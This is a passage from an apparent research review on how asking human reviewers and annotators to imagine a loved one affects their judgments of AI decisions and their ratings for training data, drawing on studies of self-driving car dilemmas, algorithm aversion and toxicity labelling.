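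Parents sometimes prefer not to act. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall of vaccine-related information* describes an experiment by Ritov and Baron in which a disease kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine prevents it but can have fatal side effects. Participants decide whether to vaccinate their child as the vaccine's death rate rises from 0 to 10 in 10,000. Many refuse even when the vaccine is safer than the disease. This is compatible with the table, where 43% of imagined parents also refused a vaccine that halved the risk of death.

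Strong feelings don't determine what people choose either. Participants in the parental and medical roles reported stronger emotional reactions than those in the patient role, and people with stronger reactions were somewhat more likely to choose treatment. But participants in the parent and physician roles both reacted strongly and still differed on the vaccine.

Physicians have shown a similar difference between choosing for themselves and choosing for others. Sleep Review's *Making a recommendation changes how doctors think about medical choices* describes a treatment that halved the rate of adverse events from an infection but killed 1% of patients and permanently paralysed 4%. When physicians imagined being infected, 62.9% decided against the treatment, but when they imagined an infected patient, 48.5% advised against it. A patient who asks "What would you do?" may therefore get different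 advice from one who asks "What should I do?" The researchers cautioned that physicians don't always decide better for others.

Thinking about one patient instead of many made little consistent difference. Participants who imagined being physicians chose the vaccine more often than those who imagined being medical directors, by 10 percentage points, but the two groups chose chemotherapy equally often. Several other studies found no reliable difference between these perspectives. These results weaken the suggestion, from Redelmeier and Tversky's finding about doctors who ordered extra tests, that picturing an individual reliably makes professionals do more.

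### Caution depends on the subject

People's caution for others varies with what is at stake. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* argues that people are more careful with another person's physical safety than with their own. Earlier studies it reviews typically found no such difference for money. In minor matters of personal relationships, people chose more risk for others than for themselves. A loan reviewer and a hospital reviewer could therefore respond differently when asked to imagine a loved one, although these studies compared choices for oneself with choices for other people in general, not for loved ones.

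At the end of life, caution often means continuing treatment. In *Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making*, a Norwegian survey, people were more willing to forgo treatment for themselves than for the survey's fictional patients. The paper suggests that respondents did not want to be responsible for another person's death. Similarly, in *Factors underlying surrogate medical decision-making in middle eastern and east Asian women*, women gave more weight to the fear of losing a loved one, and to guilt about not having tried everything, when they took the relative's position than when they took the patient's.

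These feelings would push a reviewer who imagines her mother towards more treatment. But Jenkins's participants were more willing to let a suffering friend die than a stranger. Perhaps people are moved mostly by fear of loss when they have to make the decision themselves, and by compassion for suffering when they only have to judge it. No experiment has tested that explanation against the others, so nobody can yet predict whether a prompt to imagine a loved one would make a reviewer of end-of-life recommendations favour more treatment or less.

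Whether greater caution leads to more objections depends on whether the AI system recommended acting or waiting. A reviewer who has become keener on treatment will object when the system advises waiting and approve when it advises surgery. One who has become more afraid of causing harm will do the reverse. If the system's decision takes effect unless she intervenes, omission bias can also make leaving it alone feel safer even when it isn't. A test of the prompt should include recommendations to act and to wait, with errors among both.

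### When more objections are worth having

If the prompt only makes a reviewer object more readily, she will catch more errors but also reject more sound decisions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as the worked example at the start showed, and on how readily she objected before.

The following table shows calculated values, not experimental results. The calculation assumes that 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and that the evaluator's ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones stays at a d′ of 1.5 while her threshold, c, falls.

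| Threshold (c) | Wrong decisions flagged (of 100) | Right decisions flagged (of 900) | Extra false alarms per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 36 | |
| 0.5 | 60 | 95 | about 3 |
| 0 | 77 | 204 | about 6 |
| −0.5 | 89 | 361 | about 13 |

Each equal drop in the threshold catches fewer additional errors than the last and adds more false alarms. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a false alarm, a prompt that lowers the threshold by half a point reduces the total harm from mistakes for a reviewer who starts at 1.0 but increases it for one who starts at 0.5. The same prompt might therefore help at a bank whose staff approve nearly everything the system decides, but do harm at a hospital where staff already question a fifth of the system's recommendations.

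How much harm a mistaken objection does depends on what happens next. If a colleague then reviews the case, the objection may waste only ten minutes. If it reverses the decision, it can take a bed from the patient who should have had it. The review is a weaker safeguard if the colleague has just imagined her own sister as the patient, because she will be more willing to confirm a mistaken objection, so she should read the file without the prompt.

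An organisation that wants more objections can ask for them directly, for example by telling reviewers to flag any decision they think has at least a 20% chance of being wrong. Reviewers won't follow the figure exactly, but the same figure applies to every applicant, and a manager can change it after seeing how many objections were justified. A loved-one prompt would be worth adding only if it helped reviewers tell wrong decisions from right ones.

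## Judging an AI's decision when a relative is affected

Research on self-driving cars comes closest to testing how imagining a loved one affects judgments of AI. People who imagined a family member in the car thought it less moral for the software to sacrifice the passengers, and few wanted to buy a car that would do so. These crash dilemmas have no correct answer, so they can't show whether imagining a relative helps people find errors. No published experiment appears to have asked people to imagine a loved one while reviewing AI decisions and then scored their verdicts for accuracy.

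### A relative in the car

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys of Americans. In the basic scenario, a self-driving car can't stop in time for ten pedestrians. It can drive on and kill them, or swerve and kill its only passenger. In the first survey, 76% of the 182 respondents thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger.

In the third survey, which added companions, 259 people imagined riding alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. Those who imagined riding with a family member rated the sacrifice as less moral than those who imagined riding alone, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = .003). But they still leaned towards saving the pedestrians, with an average rating above the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval 54 to 66 out of 100).

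Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*. When the car had two passengers, there were 20 pedestrians instead of 10, so the ratio of pedestrians to passengers stayed the same. About 78% of the people who imagined riding alone chose to swerve. Fewer did so with a colleague in the car, and fewer still with a relative, which suggests that the relationship mattered as well as the presence of a second person.

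Martin, Kusev and van Schaik found in *Autonomous Vehicles* that imagining a relative in the car could reverse the average judgment. In their experiment, 300 people rated the morality of swerving and of driving on, each on a ten-point scale. Each person's score was the rating for swerving minus the rating for driving on, so a positive score meant a preference for swerving. Among the half whose scenario placed them in the car, those who imagined riding alone averaged 1.11, and those who imagined riding with a family member averaged −1.20. On average, the second group thought it more moral to drive into 20 pedestrians than to sacrifice themselves and their relative. The gap between the groups is about 0.6 standard deviations, much larger than any effect that imagining a stranger's feelings has on concern.

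The other half read that they might be in the car or among the pedestrians, and in the family version their relative might also be in either place. These participants strongly preferred swerving, with average scores of 4.35 without a relative and 3.83 with one, a difference that was not reliable. A relative therefore changed the judgment only when the scenario put that relative on one side. Most loved-one prompts also put the relative on one side. For example, "Imagine that the applicant is your sister" makes her the applicant and not one of the other people the decision affects.

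In both experiments, participants imagined dying alongside their relative. The comparison shows the effect of adding a relative when participants already imagined their own lives at risk, but neither experiment tested a case where only the relative was in danger. A loan reviewer has nothing of her own at stake, so she may react less strongly than someone who pictures herself in the car.

Some people also want the machine to take relationships into account. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Differential Interpersonal Relationships on People' Expectations for Moral Decision-Making*, asked 185 people in China about a self-driving car that could save its five passengers by hitting a stranger. Participants were most likely to expect the car to save its passengers when its owner was among them, less likely when the owner's friend was, and least likely when all five were strangers.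 They also rated the car's favouritism as more moral than a fair decision. In a second study, with 188 people and more realistic situations, participants again preferred favouritism when the machine was distributing something, but the relationship made no reliable difference when the machine was protecting someone.

Nobody in these studies had to imagine a relative of their own, but the results suggest a problem with measuring errors. If an AI assistant gives its owner's friend an earlier appointment than a stranger with a better claim, some evaluators may think the decision is right. Asking evaluators to imagine a loved one could make more of them think so, which would make it harder to agree on what counts as an error.

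### Approving of a rule and buying it

The largest gap in the American surveys was between what people approved of and what they wanted for themselves. In the third survey, participants thought a car that minimised casualties was more moral than one that always protected its passengers, but they were less willing to buy it. On a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying was 50 for the car that protected its passengers and 19 for the car that minimised casualties, when they imagined that the second car would sacrifice them and their family member.

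Bonnefon and colleagues explain this as a *social dilemma*, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person gains by not cooperating. Suppose a city has 100 crashes a year in which a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. If every car minimises casualties, 100 people die, compared with 1,000 if every car protects its passenger. A family that rides and walks about as much as everyone else therefore faces a tenth of the risk from these crashes when every car minimises casualties.

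Now suppose one family in that city buys a protective car. Its members no longer risk being sacrificed by their own car, and the extra deaths fall on pedestrians who are almost all strangers. The family gains by switching, no matter what other people drive. Every other family has the same incentive, and if they all switch, the city ends up with 1,000 deaths. Someone can therefore understand both choices, sincerely support the casualty-minimising rule for the city, and still want an exception for her own children.

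A law could remove the exception, but participants didn't want one. In the sixth survey, 393 people imagined riding alone, with a family member or with their own child. Even those who imagined riding alone mostly disagreed that the government should require cars to minimise casualties in this way (95% confidence interval 36 to 48 out of 100). Li and colleagues found that support for both the sacrifice and the requirement was lowest when the passenger was the participant's child. Across all participants in the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could increase deaths overall if people delayed buying cars that crash less often.

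Participants answered different questions when they rated morality and when they stated purchase intentions, so neither set of answers is simply their "true" opinion. People who evaluate AI systems face both kinds of question. An auditor assessing a lending policy judges a rule for everyone. An official deciding whether to overturn one refusal can make an exception to a rule she otherwise supports, which is closer to choosing a car for her family. The crash surveys suggest that imagining a relative could affect the official more than the auditor, although no experiment has compared the two tasks.

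The purchase intentions were hypothetical too. Nobody could buy either car in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues describe their results as public feeling at the very beginning of a new issue. Martin and colleagues also argue that people were reluctant partly because they read only the passenger's side. According to the abstract of *The Construction of Utilitarian Moral Behaviour* (Martin, 2020), people who considered both positions wanted to buy and ride in the casualty-minimising car, whether the scenario involved themselves, a stranger or a family member. The incentives behind the social dilemma remain, but people's answers evidently don't always follow them.

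### The same crash from the car and from the road

People judge a crash differently depending on which position they imagine themselves in, even when no relative is involved. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies of how people judge crashes involving self-driving cars. The first recruited 807 Americans and analyzed the answers of the 609 who responded within the time limits. A car had to kill either one passenger or one pedestrian, and participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In the seventh, a laboratory study in Denmark, 128 people judged 28 different crashes from all three positions.

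| Imagined position | First study: chose to kill the pedestrian | Danish study, up to 60 seconds to decide | Danish study, under 5 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 23% | 43% | 32% |
| Observer | 31% | 50% | 39% |
| Passenger | 32% | 58% | 55% |

People tended to protect whoever they imagined being. But in the first study, two-thirds of those who imagined being the passenger still chose to sacrifice the passenger. Many participants seem to have thought it wrong for a car to kill someone on a crossing, and imagining themselves as the passenger only partly overcame that belief.

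In the Danish study, the gap between passengers and pedestrians was 15 percentage points when people had up to a minute to decide and 23 points when they had five seconds. When Frank and colleagues combined the online studies, they found reliable differences between positions among people under time pressure but not among those with longer to decide. If loved-one prompts work the same way, they could bias a rater who spends a few seconds on each item more than a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a file.

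One of the online studies comes closer to testing family feeling. Its crash scenario had a child in the back seat, and the researchers asked participants whether they had young children. Parents didn't judge the crash reliably differently from other people, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference. Frank and colleagues suggest that parents don't picture their own children in such a scene. If so, evaluators who are parents won't necessarily think of their own families when a file mentions a child, and a prompt to imagine a loved one would add something they don't already do.

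*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) confirmed the effect of position in four experiments with 1,390 people in Germany. Two experiments set one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two set one pedestrian against the same numbers of passengers. In all four, people who imagined being a pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people who imagined being a passenger were the least willing. The size of the overall difference (*w*) ranged from .22 to .26, where .10 is conventionally small and .30 is medium.

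People's judgments depended on the number of lives at stake as well as the position they imagined themselves in. Most who imagined being the passenger would accept their own death to save several pedestrians, and most who imagined being the pedestrian would do the same to save several passengers. But the two groups never agreed completely, even when the choice was between one life and ten.

People might have claimed to be more selfless than they were. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment, in which 1,380 people imagined being a single pedestrian facing a car with five passengers. One group said directly whether the car should kill the passengers to save the pedestrian. The other group saw two statements, one that the car should do this and one about whether they were born in November or December. They reported only whether they agreed with exactly one statement, or with both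 or neither. No answer revealed an individual's view of the crash, but because about 15.8% of Germans are born in those two months, the researchers could work out what proportion of the group favored killing the passengers.

The estimates were almost identical, at 41.0% for direct questions and 40.1% for indirect ones. About four in ten people would have the car kill five others to save them, and they were willing to say so when asked directly. People may be less frank about favouring a relative in a professional review, since an employer could discipline them for it.

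The observers' answers also make it harder to choose a comparison group. In Frank and colleagues' online studies, observers judged almost exactly as passengers did. The researchers suggest this is because most participants often travelled by car. In Germany, observers sided more with pedestrians in some experiments and with passengers in others. People who aren't told to take a side may still see a case from the position they know best. Reviewers who have all been approved for mortgages, for example, might see a case more from the position of approved applicants than of refused ones.

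### How people judge AI when nobody close is involved

People asked to imagine a loved one would already have opinions about AI. Lu, Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies of when people prefer AI to humans, with more than 80,000 participants in total. As MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) explains, people tend to prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to a person's individual circumstances. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human. For example, patients may want a human doctor to look for skin cancer even when AI is more accurate, because they feel that their case is unique.

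This theory suggests one way a loved-one prompt could make people harsher on AI. A reviewer may be content for software to sort anonymous applications but feel that her sister's situation needs a person's attention. She would then trust the system less without finding anything wrong with its decision. The meta-analysis didn't test such a prompt, and people can prefer a human decision-maker without objecting to a particular decision.

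Even when no relative is affected, people often judge an AI's decision more harshly than the same decision by a human. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) found this in a US survey experiment on employment and unemployment decisions, published in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Respondents thought algorithms were less fair, more prone to error and less transparent, but not consistently more biased. White respondents penalised algorithms more than minority respondents did on fairness, accuracy and transparency. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) also compared identical assessments by humans and algorithms in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*.

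The penalty seems to depend on what people have to do. In a meta-analysis summarised by the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred it from humans, while bystanders who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. This doesn't contradict the RAND result, because judging a decision about someone's job is different from judging the quality of advice. The findings suggest that a chatbot rater, who normally never has to act on the answers, could judge them more like a user if she imagined her father relying on them.

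High stakes can make people reject AI when they would do better to use it. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found that people avoided algorithms more often as the consequences of an error became more serious, which reduced their chance of success. Imagining a loved one also makes a decision feel more serious. If this leads reviewers to reject AI more often too, they could become less accurate on the decisions where mistakes do the most harm.

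People who suffer from an algorithm's decision may also judge the whole system by that outcome. In an experiment reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants were told that an algorithm had passed or failed them. Those who had failed rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale than those who had passed. Learning that the algorithm's error rates were very biased between demographic groups lowered ratings by only about 0.4 points. Yet the error rates were evidence of the algorithm's quality, and a participant's own result was not, because the researchers had assigned passes and failures at random. A reviewer who imagines her sister being refused could make the same mistake of giving a painful outcome more weight than evidence that the system is unreliable.

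*Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which consumers were less averse to algorithms when they had to decide with someone else, apparently because they wanted a neutral party. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, participants expected an AI to be more impartial than a human, though most still preferred to have a human allocate things. A person thinking about two competing applicants may value that impartiality, but may see it as indifference if she imagines her sister as one of them.

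People's opinions about AI also depend on what they were thinking about beforehand. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered survey experiment with more than 11,000 respondents. Those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters became less concerned about discrimination by AI. A prompt to imagine a loved one could therefore make the software look better by comparison if it reminds a reviewer of the rude bank clerk who once refused her sister.

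### A friend disadvantaged by a biased system

In the closest experiment outside traffic, *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2024) asked 604 Americans to think of a real friend of a different race who was like them in gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which they and the friend used the same automated system and one of them did worse. For example, a bank's website offered one of them a loan at a higher interest rate, or an insurer charged one of them more for the same car insurance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to do worse in every scenario or to see the friend do worse in every scenario.

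The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's regression results. Higher scores in the first row mean participants found the outcome more questionable or problematic.

| | White participants: friend lost out | White participants: they lost out | Participants of colour: friend lost out | Participants of colour: they lost out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned the outcome | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
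| Trusted the system | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Felt negative emotions | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Participants of colour questioned the outcome more when they lost out themselves, while White participants questioned it more when their friend, who was always a person of colour, lost out. The two groups reacted in opposite directions on all three measures, although the difference in emotion among White participants was not quite reliable.

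White participants also rated the outcomes as more likely in everyday life when the friend lost out (4.3 against 3.5). Their answers may therefore reflect what they know about racial discrimination as much as loyalty to a friend. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody read about a stranger of another race. It also can't show that anyone became better at spotting bias, since every scenario described an unequal outcome.

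The result still matters for designing a prompt. Most reviewers who picture a relative will probably picture someone of their own race, so they could give extra attention to people like themselves. Asking them to picture a friend from another group might direct that attention to people in that group instead. Kim and colleagues' White participants were more suspicious on behalf of such a friend than on their own, so closeness to oneself doesn't always determine how suspicious people are.

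Participants also questioned the systems most about insurance premiums, the salaries of recommended jobs and interest rates, and least about estimates of disease risk, job interviews and voice recognition. A prompt might therefore increase suspicion less for loans, where people are already suspicious, than for a health app.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments measured whether people caught an AI's mistakes. Two recent studies did score AI-assisted decisions, and a researcher could use a similar design and ask participants to imagine a loved one.

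*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's help, or with both an AI's help and explanations about fairness. Overall accuracy was about 60% in every condition, but the share of parole denials that were correct was 45% when people worked alone, 53% with the AI, and 63% with the AI and explanations. The explanations also reduced differences by race and sex in accuracy and false-positive rates. Researchers could replace the explanations with a prompt to imagine a loved one, and use the same measures to test whether it changes accuracy, the kind of mistake people make, and the groups those mistakes affect.

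*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive and story-like explanations led people to follow an AI's predictions more often, and that much of the increase came from predictions that were wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a single accuracy score would have hidden this effect. Imagining a loved one also involves responding to a story, but it would probably lead people to resist the AI rather than follow it.

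Such an experiment might need only about 330 people, fewer than took part in many of the crash experiments. Suppose each reviewer checks 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong, as in the worked example at the start. Each reviewer's d′ would then have a standard error of about 0.35 from chance alone. If reviewers' real ability also varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 (an assumed figure), their measured scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.53. Detecting an average improvement of 0.2 in d′ with the conventional 80% probability would then take about 110 reviewers in each of three groups: no prompt, imagining the applicant, and imagining a loved one.

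### From crashes to loans, benefits and chatbots

Crash dilemmas leave out most of what a reviewer does. They state exactly who will die under each option, and Bonnefon and colleagues note that their scenarios included no uncertainty about outcomes, so participants only had to decide what they valued. Someone checking a refused loan also has to find factual errors, and a prompt that changed her values might not affect how well she finds them.

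The people whom a favorable decision could harm are also much easier to overlook in lending. Anyone judging a crash can see the ten pedestrians, and many participants accepted the passenger's death because of their number. In a loan decision, the cost of a mistaken approval falls on the bank, on borrowers who later pay higher rates, and sometimes on an applicant who takes on a debt she can't afford. Of these, only the applicant appears in the file. A reviewer who imagines her sister might therefore find it easier to be partial than a participant in a crash study, although she also has less reason to be, because nobody's life is at risk. Because these differences work in opposite directions, the size of the effect in crashes is a poor guide to its size in lending. The allocation of hospital beds is a closer match, since saving one patient can plainly harm another.

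Most people have been both passengers and pedestrians, but many people who review welfare decisions have never depended on a benefit payment. Dong and colleagues found that non-claimants misjudged claimants' views of AI even when paid to predict them accurately. Grgić-Hlača and Weller (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that political views and personal experience of bail decisions influenced which facts people thought a bail algorithm could fairly use. Imagining a sister on benefits may not affect reviewers' judgments in the same way as having lived on benefits themselves.

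Chatbot answers differ even more from crashes, because a good answer for one person usually takes nothing from anyone else. But a rater may still want an exception to a rule she supports. She may think that a chatbot should avoid giving exact drug doses to the public, but want it to give one to her father, a retired pharmacist. If she follows a prompt to imagine a loved one and marks the cautious answer as worse, her rating is right for her father but may be wrong for the other people who will ask the same question.

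## What perspective instructions do to the ratings used to train AI

Developers train models on ratings, so a rater who sides with her imagined sister can affect everyone who later uses the model, while a reviewer who does the same affects one file. In the closest experiments, asking raters to recall their own lives made them harsher on average, while people asked to predict a particular group's reactions tended to underestimate how many of its members would call a comment toxic.

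### How a shared shift gets into a model

A *label* is the answer a model learns to reproduce, such as "toxic" for an abusive comment. Developers usually produce it by combining several people's ratings. Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among raters, that developers often take a majority vote, which can hide minority views. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) explains that toxicity detectors learn to predict the average rater's assessment. If a new guideline changes that average, the detector learns to predict the new one.

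Combining ratings removes some errors but not others. For a numerical rating averaged over n raters, the expected squared error is

mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

*Bias* is how far the ratings lie from the target on average, and *variance* is how widely they scatter around their own average. The formula assumes that the raters' individual errors are independent.

Suppose raters score the harm in a post from 1 to 5, the correct average is 2.8, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 (a variance of 1.44). A new guideline raises everyone's rating by 0.3 points. These figures are invented, but the shift is close to one measured in an experiment.

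| Raters per post | Squared error, no shift | Squared error, everyone 0.3 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With one rater, the scatter makes the shift hard to see. With 100 raters, the scatter is nearly gone, and the shift accounts for about 86% of the remaining error. Hiring more raters would make the label more stable without bringing it any closer to 2.8.

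A consistent shift in ratings still affects the model when each post has only a few raters. The model learns from thousands of posts, so random errors on different posts partly cancel out during training, but a shift in the same direction on every post does not. The shift can also change labels. If developers call a post toxic when its average rating exceeds 3, adding 0.3 to every average changes the label of each post that would have averaged between 2.7 and 3.

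Real raters' errors are not fully independent. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, add a term for this:

mean squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/n

V is the variance of the raters' errors, and γ is the correlation between two raters' errors. Their errors can be correlated because they share a culture or follow the same media. If γ is 0.1 in the example, an error of 0.144 remains no matter how many raters the developer hires, even without the new guideline.

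### Raters who first recall their own lives

Munir and colleagues tested whether raters judge hate speech differently after thinking about their own experience. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada and gave each ten short posts about immigration, religion or gender. The researchers wrote the posts to be ambiguous, without slurs or threats. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

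Before labelling, 60 of the participants read a short story about a local dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery that had celebrated a minority religion's holiday. A chatbot then asked them up to five questions about their connection to the subject, to draw out experiences related to class, language, race, disability and other parts of their lives. It did not ask for their opinion of the dispute. A language model turned their answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 participants labelled the posts without these steps.

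The researchers measured the spread of labels as *entropy*, which is 0 bits when everyone chooses the same label and 2.32 bits when people split evenly among all five.

| Posts | Mean harm without the conversation | Mean harm after it | Spread of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 2.78 | 3.12 | Wider (1.88 to 2.05 bits) |
| Religion | 2.53 | 3.33 | About the same |
| More than one theme | 2.91 | 3.27 | About the same |
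| Gender | 2.94 | 2.88 | Wider (1.74 to 2.11 bits) |

Judging by the averages, harm ratings for immigration posts also rose from about 2.75 to 3.09. The conversation raised harm ratings on 25 of the 30 posts, and the share of "clearly harmful" labels grew from 9.5% to 17.3%. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = .029). The results for individual themes are less certain because each is based on only six to ten posts.

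The researchers chose half the participants for their relevant experience, such as migrants for the posts on immigration. The conversation raised these participants' ratings by 0.28 points, less than the 0.40 points for the others. People without the relevant experience often drew on other knowledge. For instance, some judged posts about gender by what they knew of social class or the region where they grew up.

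### Better detection or a lower threshold

The harsher ratings alone don't show whether raters noticed more harm or just became more willing to object. Munir and colleagues argue that the wider spread of labels is evidence against the idea that participants simply gave the answers the researchers seemed to want. If everyone had done that, the labels should have moved closer together.

The argument is strongest for the gender posts, where raters moved in opposite directions and the average hardly changed. It is much weaker for the religion posts, where the average rating rose by 0.8 points and the spread stayed about the same. A general increase in severity would produce that pattern, but so would raters all noticing the same hidden meaning. The spread could also widen if only some participants tried to please the researchers.

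The raters' written reasons give some support to the idea that they detected harm better after the conversation. In a sample of 240 explanations, 51% of those written after the conversation drew on the rater's own experience, group membership or knowledge of how people use such language, compared with 21% of the others. Explanations based only on the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. Some raters used their background to justify a lower harm rating, so the conversation did not simply lead them to object.

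But two of the 12 people in this sample who had the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. The language model also wrote accounts for all 12, and five of those accounts contained something the participant had not expressed. A rater who consults such an account may be responding partly to the model's version of her life.

The experiment can't settle the question because it included no clearly harmless posts, such as a complaint about hospital waiting times that had nothing to do with immigrants. The researchers chose only posts that members of the targeted group would plausibly read differently from other people, so they couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate.

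Recalling one's own life can also be unpleasant. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), 30 annotators linked their labels to parts of their identity. Some found the memories painful, some chose not to engage, and others noticed the limits of their own perspective and revised their judgments. A loved-one prompt requires less disclosure, but a rater who pictures her mother as the target of one hateful post after another may still find the work distressing.

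### Predicting how a group would react

Raters can draw on real information when they recall their own experience, but they have to guess when they judge on someone else's behalf. Developers sometimes ask for these guesses because recruiting members of every affected group is slow and expensive.

Amin and colleagues measured how accurate the guesses are. They used 120 online comments from *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and collected further ratings from non-binary people. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people said whether they themselves found each comment toxic. Other participants then estimated what percentage of a group would call the comment toxic, and the researchers compared these estimates with the group's own ratings.

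People consistently guessed too low. Language models given the same task made smaller errors for all three groups, and some guessed too high. For women's judgments, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of ratings from three to five women.

A guess about women can be as accurate as women's own answers because a single yes-or-no answer is a poor estimate of a percentage. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's answer counts as either 0% or 100%, and its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Someone who always guessed 40% would be 20 points too low, for a squared error of only 0.04, the same as expected from the average of six women's answers. With more than six women, asking them is more accurate, and the advantage grows with each additional answer because the guesser's error stays the same.

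People made larger errors when predicting the other sex's judgments, especially when women predicted men's. Amin and colleagues suggest that two mistakes can add together. A man estimating women's reactions may know few women who find such comments toxic, and may also apply his own higher threshold for toxicity. If each mistake lowers his estimate by 10 points, together they lower it by 20, which makes the squared error four times as large as either mistake would alone. A rater who uses her sister to represent all women could similarly both generalise from one person and misjudge what that person thinks.

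People did better than several models at a different task, predicting whether men or non-binary people would object more to a particular comment. The correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.31 for people predicting their own group's reactions, and between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the models. But one of the best models did about as well as people when it used little or moderate reasoning. People and the best models did not differ reliably in predicting differences between women and men.

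Some models became less accurate when they reasoned at length, because they applied a definition of toxicity instead of estimating the group's reaction. One model estimated that 42% of non-binary people would call a hostile comment about men toxic, reasoning that the comment did not target them. The true figure was 89%. Human raters could make a similar mistake if a guideline asked them to estimate how many users would object to an answer and also to imagine a loved one reading it. They might instead report how strongly they would object on that person's behalf.

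### Whether predicting adds anything to one's own opinion

These results show how accurate the estimates were, but not whether thinking about the group made them more accurate than the raters' own opinions. A study of American political groups allows a rough comparison. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) analysed ratings of 2,338 YouTube comments on cable news videos. Democrats, Republicans and Independents rated how offensive they found the comments, then estimated how offensive the other two groups would find them (vicarious ratings).

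In the table, 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column averages each group's results for the two groups it predicted.

| Raters | Agreement within their own group | Own ratings compared with everyone else's | Predictions compared with the predicted groups' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
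| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The vicarious ratings matched other groups about as well as the raters' own opinions did. The comparison is only approximate, because one column pools everyone outside the group and the other averages two results. Still, it gives no evidence that trying to see the comments as another group would brought raters closer to that group. This result fits the finding by Eyal, Steffel and Epley that imagining another person's view does not reliably improve accuracy.

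Pandita and colleagues conclude that Independents can stand in for the other groups fairly well, and developers on a small budget might recruit slightly more of them. But Independents' own ratings also agreed best with everyone else's, so they may simply hold views closer to the middle. Agreement was low everywhere, even within parties. Predicting what Republicans think is hard partly because Republicans disagree with one another about as much as with other people.

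Researchers can also encourage raters to consider another person's perspective, then compare their labels with those of experts. *Labeling in Their Shoes* (Kwon, Clark and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of encouragement, called *cognitive empathy priming*, to improve labels for sexist material. Expert consensus provides the criterion that Munir and colleagues lacked, but experts have their own biases. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites a classifier trained on expert labels that flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets associated with white users. Raters who came to agree with those experts would have learned the same bias.

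### Outsiders who miss harm and outsiders who exaggerate it

Goyal and colleagues took a more direct approach and recruited members of the affected groups. They formed separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group, and asked all three to rate the same comments. Raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they judged comments related to identity.

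Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared insiders and outsiders on a larger scale in *ModelCitizens*. They collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts that mentioned one of eight groups. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic, offensive or harmful it was to that group. Nobody had to imagine belonging to the group, but outsiders still had to judge harm to a group they didn't belong to.

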